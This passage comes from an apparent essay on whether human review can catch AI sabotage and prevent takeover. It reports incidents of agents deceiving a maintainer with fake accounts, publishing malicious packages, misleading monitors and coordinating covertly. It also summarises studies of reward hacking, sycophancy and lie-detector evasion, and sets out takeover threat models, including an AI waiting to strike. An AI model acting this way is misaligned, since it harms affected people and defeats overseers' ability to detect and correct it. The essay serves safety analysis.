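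The number of attempts matters more as agents work longer. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says that persistence gives long-running models more opportunities to take unwanted actions. During limited internal use of one such model, the company saw failures that its earlier tests had missed. It paused access, built new tests and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before restoring limited use. Unwanted actions aren't necessarily sabotage, but this response shows how catching one can lead to safeguards against others.

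### Bug or sabotage?

A developer who finds the weakened refund check will probably fix it and move on, which is reasonable because nearly all software faults are mistakes.

Suppose one serious fault in 1,000 is deliberate. The developer notices that the agent left the change to the refund check out of its summary, and thinks this omission is 20 times more likely with sabotage than with an honest mistake. The odds of sabotage rise from 1:999 to 20:999, a probability of about 2%, which is too low to persuade anyone to shut down a useful agent.

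If the developer finds a second fault with an equally suspicious omission, the probability of sabotage rises to about 29%. With a third, it reaches 89%, but only if someone considers the three faults together. If three developers each fix one and close the ticket, each sees a 2% chance of sabotage, and nobody at the company notices the pattern.

This calculation is too generous because it treats the three omissions as unrelated. An honest agent with a bad habit would also leave things out repeatedly. A reviewer would need to know whether the omissions all favor the same outcome, such as making refunds easier to issue, or merely reflect the same sloppiness.

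According to the FRC standard, auditors also find it difficult to tell fraud from error in matters of judgment, such as an estimate of how many customers will fail to pay. *Transparency, bias, and reproducibility across science* calls the results of the worst trials Carlisle identified "either entirely messed up or clearly fraudulent". Such a trial is useless to a patient either way, but the difference matters a lot to the journal, because an editor who suspects fraud has a reason to look at everything else the author has published.

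When auditors find a misstatement, the FRC requires them to consider whether it points to fraud. If it does, they must reconsider what else managers have told them, since "an instance of fraud is unlikely to be an isolated occurrence". A software company could similarly keep a shared record of serious faults in agents' work, including what the agent said about each change, and have someone look for patterns. This would take some effort, and most of the patterns would have innocent explanations.

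False alarms make sabotage hard to catch, because honest projects also contain errors and dead ends. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that auditors could barely tell research sabotaged by a human expert from honest research. If only 1% of projects were sabotaged and auditors performed as they did in the study, about 1.6% of the projects they flagged would be real cases. A company would soon tire of investigating about 60 honest projects for every sabotaged one. The study used one saboteur and ten research questions, so these figures may not apply elsewhere.

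### The most and least exposed work

Sabotage is hardest to catch where honest experts disagree about what good work looks like. Suppose an AI company asks an agent which of five ideas for making models safer should get the next month of computing time. The agent deliberately recommends the second best, without writing anything false. A reviewer might prefer another idea but would have little reason to suspect sabotage, because people often disagree about such choices and nobody will find out what the best idea would have achieved.

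Long analyses are exposed for a different reason. They involve many small choices, such as which years of data to include, how to handle missing values, and which measure of success to report. Ten such choices with two defensible options each give 1,024 possible analyses. If each had a 5% chance of misleading by accident, and 20 of them were independent, the chance that at least one misleads would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Analyses of the same data overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but an agent can run hundreds of them in an afternoon and report the one that best serves its goal. A reviewer who checks every step of that analysis will find no error, because each choice is defensible.

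*Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives a related example from AI safety research, in which researchers combine many pieces of evidence into an overall judgment of whether a system is safe. The pieces may be correlated, and a reviewer could agree with each of them even though the conclusion is far too strong. These judgments are unusually important for preventing takeover because people may rely on them when deciding whether to release a more powerful model.

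Work is much less exposed to sabotage if a machine can check the result against an exact standard. An agent can't get a false step past a sound proof checker by writing a persuasive summary, and a reviewer doesn't need to know whether a rejected proof was a mistake or a trick. Sorting a list, balancing accounts against bank records and making a program faster without changing its output are also fairly safe, as long as the check covers what people care about.

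A saboteur would target whatever the automated checks don't cover, such as the statement of a theorem or a security weakness that no test covers. The agent must also have no control over the checks. If it writes both a program and its tests, passing those tests is little evidence that the program is safe. Jia Tan hid the XZ Utils backdoor among test files, where most programmers wouldn't expect an attack.

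### Reasons to worry less

Sabotage, unlike error, requires a motive. Jia Tan, the pseudonymous maintainer who put a backdoor in XZ Utils, presumably wanted access to other people's computers, and scientists who invent data usually want to publish. To commit sabotage, an AI would need a goal that conflicts with what people want, the ability to plan around its reviewers, and a reason to think that sabotage would serve the goal. People who see AI as a tool doubt that an AI would develop any of these by accident.

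The motive could be fairly modest, though. If training rewards an agent for results that look good, the agent might learn to hide a failed test without any larger plan. That would make its reports untrustworthy, but it would fall far short of a coordinated attempt to weaken a company's defences.

There is little evidence of sabotage by deployed models. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) found no confirmed sabotage of safety research by four models from 2025, but they acknowledge that a model might attempt it only when confident it wouldn't be caught. More recently, according to Shenoy and colleagues, OpenAI reported undisclosed withholding of help in its internal safety research. Here too, it is hard to tell from poor work alone whether it was intentional.

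The lack of evidence of sabotage is somewhat reassuring. If current agents often sabotaged their work clumsily, then by the arithmetic above even poor reviewers would have caught some of it, and somebody would probably have recognised at least a few cases as deliberate. The lack of evidence is less reassuring about rare or skilful sabotage, which would leave a similar record to no sabotage. Companies are right to spend most of their everyday review time on errors, but to judge the risk of takeover they also need to know how well review would work against an agent trying to defeat it, even if they think such an agent is unlikely.

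Concealment can also give a saboteur away. It may require a hidden script or a false explanation, which a plain error doesn't need, and these additions may have side effects. The xz backdoor slowed down logins because it did extra work to hook itself into another program. A disguised command is also much better evidence of intent than a missing check. These clues help reviewers most against elaborate attacks, and are absent when the sabotage consists of leaving something out.

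Reviewers can go beyond reading by running their own tests, asking for the raw data, or having someone else repeat the work. For nine months from June 2023, the journal *Anaesthesia* asked for patient data and statistical code whenever it sent a randomised trial to reviewers (Bramley, 2024, *Ask, and it shall be given you*).

Independent repetition can expose sabotage because it doesn't rely on the saboteur's account. If a second team starts from the original question, collects its own data and gets a different answer, the company knows that something is wrong even if nobody can find the fault in the first analysis. But if the second team consists of copies of the model that did the first analysis, it may repeat the same choices. Repetition is also expensive, and two honest teams can disagree.

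A company could keep the cost down by repeating only some of the work and not letting the agent know which. The FRC similarly requires auditors to make some of their checks unpredictable. Suppose the company repeats a random 10% of an agent's analyses, and repeating an analysis always exposes any sabotage in it. Over 20 sabotage attempts, the chance of exposing at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, which is again 88%. An agent that needs to stay hidden would have good reason not to start. But an agent that needs only one success would have a 90% chance of getting its first attempt through, so if one success could be disastrous, the company would have to repeat all of the work before acting on the result.

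## Does human judgment make the AI itself better aligned?

Human review changes an AI's tendencies only if developers train later versions on the reviewers' judgments. Whether that training makes the AI better aligned depends on which behavior the reviewers reward.

### How approval becomes a reward

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer. Asking a person about every answer during training would cost too much, so developers train a second program, called a reward model, to predict people's choices and score any answer. They then have the AI produce many answers and adjust it to make high-scoring ones more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

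Developers want correct answers, but this process trains the AI to produce answers that the reward model predicts people will approve. If people tend to miss a certain kind of mistake, the reward model will probably also give high scores to answers that contain it, so training won't penalize the AI for making it.

Suppose someone asks an AI why the online shop charges some customers twice. One answer is correct but plain. The other is wrong but convincing, with a confident explanation and a tidy table of irrelevant test results. Raters who spot the mistake always choose the correct answer, while raters who miss it choose the convincing one 80% of the time. If a share *s* of raters spot the mistake, then

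share choosing the correct answer = *s* + 0.2(1 − *s*)

The correct answer wins most comparisons only if *s* is above 37.5%. Training can turn a small majority either way into a very large one. In the standard mathematical model that Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, the effect with two possible answers is

odds of the wrong answer after training = odds before × (share choosing wrong ÷ share choosing correct)^*β*

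where *β* is how hard training pushes towards high scores. If the AI gives the wrong answer 30% of the time before training, and *β* is 10, the results are:

| Raters who spot the mistake | Raters who choose the wrong answer | How often the AI gives the wrong answer after training |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 56% | 83% |
| 50% | 40% | Less than 1% |

With somewhat more careful raters, the same training nearly eliminates the mistake instead of making it the usual answer.

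Shapira and his co-authors also tested real reward models on factual questions where the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the AI's first answer. They compared the scores for agreeing with the user's mistake and for correcting it. Agreement scored higher on about 30–40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made the AI agree with the mistake more often on those questions and correct the user more often on the rest. So human preferences favoured the truth on most questions but encouraged flattery on a large minority. The researchers suggest that raters may like supportive answers or share the user's misconception.

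Some ratings may not express a settled view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that excluding the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Better-informed raters may not be enough for questions of value like these, because people may be making up their minds as they answer.

### An experiment that made evaluators worse

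In 2024, Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether this training makes an AI's mistakes harder for people to catch (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*). They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one based on judgments of similar arguments and the other on chatbot users' general preferences. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

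They then gave 35 experienced readers three minutes to judge each answer, and gave 10 students who knew Python ten minutes to judge each program. The evaluators didn't know whether an output was produced before or after the training.

| | Questions, specialised reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' error rate before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Evaluators' error rate after training | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
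| Wrong outputs they accepted before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs they accepted after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness. With the specialised reward, the evaluators' judgments were less accurate than chance. The trained model's faulty programs were harder to read and sometimes passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often.

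These numbers now look like a poor guide to ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code and found that the reward model for the questions never saw the passage, so it could judge only how an argument sounded. The model in training saw so little of the passage that it lacked the information to answer 86–88% of the questions. Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information by design, since real evaluators don't have all of it either.

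Chandna and his co-authors then repeated the training with the general reward, giving both models the full passage. They also switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. Even when they cut the passages again, the newer model didn't become less accurate as its score rose, although it learned little. They didn't rerun the programming experiment or the tests with human evaluators, so they haven't shown that people would no longer be misled.

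Both sets of results fit the example of the two answers. Human judgment rewards an AI for learning to be accurate only when the judge can see the evidence, because without it the judge can reward only how persuasive an answer is.

Customers often have to judge an AI's claims without seeing the evidence. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied an AI shopping assistant whose customers could see only the products' prices. Training for immediate customer satisfaction greatly increased false claims. When the assistant had information that a product lacked a feature the customer wanted, it said the product had the feature 11.8% of the time before training and 67.9% afterwards. When it had no information either way, the figure rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The model's own probability estimates suggested that training had made it less committed to reporting the truth, without making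 it much more confused about what was true.

Liang and colleagues used small models. A company could also reduce this problem by asking customers for ratings after they have used the product. But some faults take years to appear, and a company that wants to train its next model this month won't wait that long.

### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" in a series of lectures hosted by Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto in November 2026. He put the chance at about 50% if AI development continues as fast as possible, according to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026).

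One reason for the warning is that training rewards AI for high scores rather than for really helping people, according to Field's (2026) summary of the two researchers' view in *'Sock puppets'*. Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* that Christiano also said AI systems can recognise when somebody is testing them and adjust to what they think the evaluator wants. If so, an AI could earn good ratings by working out what its judges want, even if its own goals were quite different.

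Christiano gave the example of a Claude agent that posted malicious code on GitHub during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. When a human maintainer blocked it, the agent created a second agent that posed as a user and argued that the request was reasonable. The first agent was trying to get a person's approval without earning it. But one incident doesn't show that training on human approval caused this behavior.

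The experiments above support Christiano's account of how training can go wrong. They don't support his three-year forecast, which also depends on how fast AI advances and what AI systems with bad goals could do. Christiano still thinks feedback has some use. Patel (2026), introducing his interview *Paul Christiano*, writes that Christiano expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models. But Christiano doesn't think any single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence.

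### When agents see each other's cheating

Review decisions can also affect agents even when no training takes place, because agents often read one another's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (November 2026), Sumer Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to study reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

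Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. Agents were told not to write code just to pass that test, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task properly. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check had labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

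Rejecting a cheat didn't fully stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. In another, Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, which reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Vaid concludes that rejection offers little protection. That seems slightly too strong, since 34% is far below 94%, but agents that saw a rejected cheat were still much more likely to cheat than agents that saw honest work.

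Other agents can learn a working cheat from the record, and an "accepted" label suggests that they are allowed to use it. Permission seems to matter even without an example. Among agents that had seen no cheat, 30 of 68 cheated after reading that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 that hadn't read this.

Vaid tested groups of agents, not human reviewers, and the models didn't learn anything permanent. The results still suggest that reviewers who reject bad work need to consider who will read it next. Suppose a developer at the online shop rejects a pull request that rewrites a test, but leaves it where other agents look for examples. That change stays out of the codebase, but the other agents may learn from it to rewrite tests themselves. Removing the rejected code might help, although Vaid didn't test this.

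Explaining the problem early reduced cheating. When the record contained one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That fell to 12 with one warning from an honest teammate and to 2 with two warnings. But a mistaken approval can do more damage than no verdict, because a warning was much less effective once the system had accepted the cheat. After a warning, 82% of agents still cheated when the cheat had been accepted, compared with 20% when it had no label.

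The habit also carried over to new problems, mostly within the same conversation. The effect largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, which gives some support to Lee's suggestion to start a new copy for each task. Models differed a lot. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted.

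### What human feedback can correct

Developers would find far fewer of these problems without human judgment, because well-informed people who take their time can catch errors that hurried evaluators reward. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the evaluators who had three minutes accepted many wrong answers. The researchers knew these answers were wrong because other people had already worked out the right ones with no time limit.

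A company can also learn from the actions its reviewers refuse. If the shop's developers keep refusing the AI's attempts to change the refund code, the company can test whether the next version still makes these attempts, and train it not to.

Somebody has to sort these records before an agent is trained on them. In the earlier example of two people approving an agent's requests, only 2 of the 30 requests the careless user refused were dangerous. An agent trained on all 30 would learn mostly about that user's preferences. Asking people why they refused would help to separate the dangerous requests from those they simply disliked. But it wouldn't reveal the 18 dangerous requests the user approved, which the training data would record as good behaviour.

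### When judgment teaches concealment

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), Cundy and Gleave trained models to answer questions about awkward facts. In one example, a finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the AI knows that the company's app has shown unsuitable content to children. A lie detector examined the model's internal activity and sent suspicious answers to a careful judge, who marked down lies. A less careful judge rated the other answers and preferred lies to the truth.

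An undetected lie scored 2, the truth scored 1 and a detected lie scored −1. If *c* is the share of lies that the detector catches, and it catches them at random, then

average score for lying = 2(1 − *c*) − *c* = 2 − 3*c*

Honesty would then earn more reward whenever *c* was above one third. But models trained by trying many answers of their own lied more than 85% of the time when the detector caught fewer than about 75% of lies. The detector didn't catch lies at random, and the models could learn which kinds got past it. One model trained with a 57% catch rate lied in 93% of its answers, while another trained with a 95% catch rate lied in 8%.

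Cundy and Gleave found two other ways to keep models honest. Models that learned from a fixed set of answers, and so couldn't experiment with their own, lied less than 25% of the time at realistic catch rates. Keeping a model close to an honest starting version also helped. A fixed rule in a computer program stood in for human judges, so the thresholds might be different with real people.

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues repeated the experiment with larger models in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026). With a detector that caught 99% of lies, the share of answers that were undetected lies fell from 34% for the smallest model to 14% for the largest. Marking down every flagged answer worked about as well as sending it to a careful judge, which supports the idea that refusals can improve later systems. But 14% is still high, and detectors trained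 on unsuitable examples sometimes flagged more than half of the truthful answers.

Most of the human catch rates reported earlier were below 75%. Those reviewers were doing different work, so that threshold may not apply to them, but quick approvals like theirs would be a risky main reward for an agent that can try thousands of approaches. Developers would do better to train on fewer, more careful judgments. Cundy and Gleave also recommend keeping some checks out of training, to show whether a model has improved or only adapted to the checks used in training.

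Training on human judgment is most likely to correct an AI's faults when the judge can see them and honest work is the easiest way to win approval. An agent that ignores instructions or answers rudely can improve a lot this way. But an AI learns to hide a fault when the fault still helps it win approval and the judge catches only some forms of it. If an AI already has a hidden aim and behaves well whenever it expects to be judged, people will approve its work and the training won't correct that aim.

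## Which routes to takeover pass a human reviewer

In July 2026 the maintainer of an open-source program rejected a change that contained malicious code. An AI agent had written the code and pressed the maintainer to accept it. The refusal is the best evidence so far for premise 5, that noticing a danger is enough to stop it.

### The maintainer who refused

The agent was taking a test at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that measures what advanced AI models can do. Agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network, and the institute ran the test 122 times with seven models. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents went beyond the task in 10 runs and took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Mythos 5 went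 beyond the task in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

In the most serious case, which Christiano also cited in Toronto, Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that getting its code into a program called myNetwork would help it complete the challenge. It opened a pull request and created false identities to win the maintainer's approval. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that a passer-by, Texas student Sinan Can Demir, warned the maintainer. The agent changed the code to make it look harmless and argued with Demir from two accounts until he began to doubt himself. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, evaluated it with Claude's help, and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer closed the request. Demir said in a Reuters interview published by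 Carrier Management (2026) that he had thought the agent was human "because it was clearly lying to me".

Human judgment worked here because the change could not go in without the maintainer, and Demir could test the code itself instead of relying on what the agent wrote about it. The refusal blocked the change but did not stop the agent, which considered coming back under a new identity and emailed malicious files to developers to get the credentials it needed to merge the change itself. UK AISI's staff stopped the agent after a security alert about unusual network traffic, ending every run within an hour of the alert.

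The test conditions were unusual. UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone and had no monitoring designed to watch the runs live. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe the challenge had no legitimate solution, but agents also overstepped in runs where they had what they needed. The agents did not break out of the test environment.

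UK AISI found no resulting harm. It says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or when the agent understood that its actions were real. The agent was pursuing its assigned task, not power. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," and warns that talk of an AI "going rogue" can hide the human decisions behind an incident.

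UK AISI credits human review and good security practice with limiting the damage, but judges that they did so only narrowly in several cases. The outcome depended on people's vigilance, not on a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. This seems a fair reading, because one refusal isn't enough to estimate a catch rate and nobody had assigned Demir to look at the code.

### Routes that need a reviewer's consent

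An AI that needs a person's approval has to deceive or persuade that person. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested how readily other models would try. They placed eight models in 100 simulated security challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. They also read the models' written reasoning to see why the models did not try the rest of the time.

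| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |
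| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Human review matters most for the models that held back from attacking because of practical obstacles, since needing a person's approval for a change is another obstacle. Without review, these models might attack more often.

The low rates for Anthropic's newer models are encouraging but hard to interpret. Those models suspected much more often that somebody was testing their alignment, which may be why they behaved well. GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of its runs that the results it received were fabricated, and it might act differently in a real network.

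Questioning an agent about its plans may not help a reviewer much. Järviniemi and colleagues took the notes Mythos 5 was working from just before it submitted the malicious code, and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. The more evidence they added, the more often the model answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. But when they let it continue the task in simulation, it attacked in every sample, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples after they added an explicit instruction not to. A reviewer who had only asked the question would have been falsely reassured by a correct answer.

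A model's reasoning can mislead automated reviewers as well. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact on the record of another incident, in which Mythos 5 attacked real systems. The monitors would have missed the attack because the model's argument that everything was simulated misled them too.

An AI can also pressure reviewers without deceiving them. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) reports that an agent allegedly published a disparaging blog post about Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the plotting tool Matplotlib, after he rejected its contribution to the project, which wasn't accepting work from agents. His refusal kept the contribution out, and the agent apologised the next day. A more capable AI could offer a reviewer money or threaten to reveal a secret. If the reviewer gave in, they would knowingly approve dangerous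 work, and Premise 5 would fail despite a perfect catch rate.

### Routes with no reviewer in the way

Mythos 5 got much further in the incident that Anthropic used to test those monitors. It was taking a similar security test, but an outside partner had mistakenly left it connected to the internet. It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from. No maintainer had to accept the package first, and 15 real systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to get into a security company's database.

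The two incidents involved the same model and the same kind of task, but they differed in other ways, so they aren't a controlled comparison. They fit the view that requiring human approval can stop an attempted break-in from succeeding. They also show how easily an agent can find a route that doesn't require approval.

People reviewed the PyPI incident only afterwards. Anthropic found it and two others in July by scanning about 141,000 records of past tests. That scan missed a fourth incident, from January, which came to light in August. UK AISI has also been searching its archive for similar behaviour, and had scanned about 40,000 old test records when iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Such searches can improve later safeguards, but they can't undo what an agent has already done.

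The most important work without an outside reviewer takes place inside the companies that build AI. AI agents there write code, run experiments and help develop the next models, often with more access than any customer would give them. Only employees can see changes to a company's training software, whereas anyone can inspect a proposed change to an open-source program. A misaligned model that influenced how its successor was trained could affect every later user without their approval.

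OpenAI's experience suggests that people inside a company can notice a problem and act on it without ending it. According to Scientific American, the company's researchers described how agents involved in a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had used an internal software store as a message board. For weeks the agents exchanged credentials, assignments and ways of breaking into systems. OpenAI rebuilt the store, revoked the credentials and deleted the board, but the agents recreated it by another method and resumed working together.

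Some evidence points the other way, including the tests in which Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage. Anthropic stresses that the models in its own incidents never pursued anything beyond the exercise they had been set, and reports that its new live monitors reliably catch and block such behaviour. An automatic block can cover places where no person is watching. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the recent incidents had different causes but shared one failure, a lack of monitoring.

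### Routes where people approve every step

In gradual disempowerment, people may review each decision and find nothing wrong with it. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, uses the mathematics of group decisions to describe how this could happen.

Their model tracks decisive coalitions, which are groups whose members can settle a decision if they agree. A coalition is minimal if it would lose this power when any member left. On a committee of five that decides by majority vote, any three members form a minimal coalition, so there are ten. Suppose the committee gives its seats to AI systems one at a time:

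| Seats held by AI | Minimal coalitions of people only | Mixed | AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

Each handover changes one seat, and each might be sensible if the AI votes more wisely than the person it replaces. But once three members are AIs, the people can no longer outvote them, and they need at least one AI's vote to take a seat back. A minimal coalition has three members throughout, so tracking only that number would miss the change. Moon and Boudreaux therefore propose measuring how decisive coalitions are distributed and who belongs to them, as well as how large the minimal ones are.

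In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition decides everything. That coalition could consist of AI systems or of one human dictator, so it matters a great deal who is in it.

AI can gain power by replacing the people who make decisions or by joining the groups that make them. It can also gain power without making decisions itself, by controlling which options people see. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (Boudreaux, 2026) calls this agenda control the most subtle of the three mechanisms, because people never learn what the AI left out.

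Suppose a city council has 20 possible plans for running its water supply and asks an AI to shortlist three. The AI favours the plan that the councillors would rank tenth, so it lists that plan with two they would like even less. The councillors study all three carefully and vote unanimously for the AI's choice. That plan may have no fault for anyone to catch, but the councillors would have preferred any of nine plans that the AI left off the list.

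The council could protect itself by also looking at a few rejected plans. If it picked three of the 17 at random, it would have a 92% chance of seeing at least one it liked better than the AI's favourite. This assumes that the AI didn't choose the sample or draw up the original list of 20.

Boudreaux suggests tracking trends such as how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision an AI handles. Override rates are as ambiguous as approval rates. The other two measures are more informative, because a person with 30 seconds per decision is unlikely to exercise much judgment, however good the advice is.

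Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to reverse a loss of control to AI: the AI systems would have to choose to hand power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from many institutions at once would be costly and complicated. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative describes an economic model that supports the point about skills. In the model, when AI gives very accurate answers, people have less reason to learn for themselves, and the stock of shared knowledge can fall past a tipping point.

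The RAND model shows that a series of reasonable handovers can add up to a loss of control, but not whether this is happening or how fast. RAND is still developing the "agency audits" that would measure it.

### What "widespread" review can promise

People who find human review reassuring may accept that some organisations will neglect it, as long as good review is widespread. Suppose 10,000 organisations use powerful AI, and each has a 99.9% chance of keeping sound review for a year. That is far better than the evidence on real reviewers would lead anyone to expect. If their lapses are independent,

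chance that all of them keep sound review = 0.999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.005%

On average, ten organisations would lapse, so a safeguard that works only if none do will almost certainly fail, even if nearly all of them are careful.

Lapses may not be independent, since many organisations use the same few AI products. If all 10,000 relied on one supplier's review system, and it had a 0.1% chance of failing, the chance that everyone kept sound review would be 99.9%. The average number of lapses would still be ten, but if the system failed, all 10,000 would lose their review at once. That would be much more dangerous than ten scattered lapses, because the organisations that normally help others recover would be affected too.

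### Why one lapse is not a takeover

A lapse in review at one organisation can lead to takeover only if its AI is misaligned and capable enough to exploit the gap. The AI must also have access to something important, such as other companies' systems or the training of new models, and escape correction by everyone else, including security teams, rival companies, courts and governments.

These conditions make an ordinary lapse much less likely to end in takeover. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1 in 10 chance that the AI is capable and misaligned, a 1 in 20 chance that such an AI has important access, and a 1 in 50 chance that it escapes correction if it has that access. One lapse would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending in takeover, and ten lapses about 1 in 1,000.

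At a leading AI company, the same chances might be 1 in 5, 1 in 2 and 1 in 10, because its models are the most capable, have the most access and may be the best at avoiding correction. Multiplied together, these would give a single lapse there a 1 in 100 chance, equal to that of 100 ordinary lapses. A few organisations therefore account for most of the risk, so the number of organisations that review AI's work is a poor measure of it.

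In the PyPI incident, a lapse led to a break-in but nothing like a takeover. The model had the ability and the access, but it was trying to finish an exercise, and Anthropic later found what it had done and notified the people affected. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats loss of control as a matter of degree. People usually have many chances to recover between a single bad action and a permanent loss of power.

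Recovery is harder to count on if an AI can copy itself, hide and work with other copies. UK AISI reports that one agent in its test left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and that later agents found and used its accounts. People removed the messages and accounts once they knew about them, but the case shows that stopping one run doesn't necessarily remove what it left for later runs to use.

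### An AI that has reason to wait

AI's need for people can reduce the risk of takeover even if reviewers miss a lot. People run the power stations, make and replace the chips, and decide which models stay switched on. An AI that turned against people too early would probably lose its electricity or be switched off. A misaligned AI that could plan ahead would therefore have reason to cooperate until it no longer needed people, which would give them time to find out what was wrong with it.

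This is the most convincing form of the argument from dependence, because it doesn't need premises 3 and 4. It holds even if nobody reads the AI's work or spots the flaw in it, as long as the AI expects an open attempt to fail.

Whether it pays to wait depends on how the AI's prospects are changing. A planner that cares only about eventual success would wait if

chance of still being in place later × chance of success later > chance of success now

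Suppose a takeover attempt would have a 5% chance of success today and a 20% chance in a year. If the AI has a 50% chance of still being in use by then, waiting gives it a 10% chance of success, so it waits. If companies replace models so quickly that it has only a 20% chance of still being in use, waiting gives it a 4% chance, and it does better to act now. Rapid replacement could therefore provoke early attempts, unless the AI expects its successors to share its aims. Early attempts may be better for people, since an attempt with a 5% chance of success will probably fail and reveal the problem.

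Current agents don't seem to plan like this. Mythos 5 took serious risks of exposure for a single exercise, and Anthropic describes its behaviour as reckless. Dependence can't deter an agent that doesn't consider the consequences. Such agents are also less likely to succeed at anything as complicated as a takeover, and their failures serve as warnings. The delay matters mainly for future systems that are better at planning.

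As Weber's point about slaves suggests, people don't necessarily control an AI that depends on them. An AI that needs operators for a power station might pay them, threaten them, or deceive them about whom they work for. If the AI instead needs people's permission, they can stop the work by refusing, as long as somebody can enforce the refusal.

The value of the delay depends on how people use it. If they develop better ways of detecting hidden aims, a few years could make a large difference. But an AI that is waiting behaves like one that is aligned, so years without an incident may persuade people to give it more access and let it run more of the equipment it depends on. That would shorten the delay without the AI having to do anything.

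Suppose a power company could return to manual control within a week today, and each year of further automation doubled that time. After five years it would need 32 weeks, so switching off the AI would mean more than half a year without a reliable electricity supply. Managers could still order this, but they would be very reluctant to. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations test whether they could restore human decision-making and keep the expertise to do so. They also suggest minimum levels of human participation in fields such as the military and critical infrastructure. The power company could run its test by operating the grid without AI for a few days each year, which would cost money but show whether its staff still knew how.

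### Reviewing a few critical decisions

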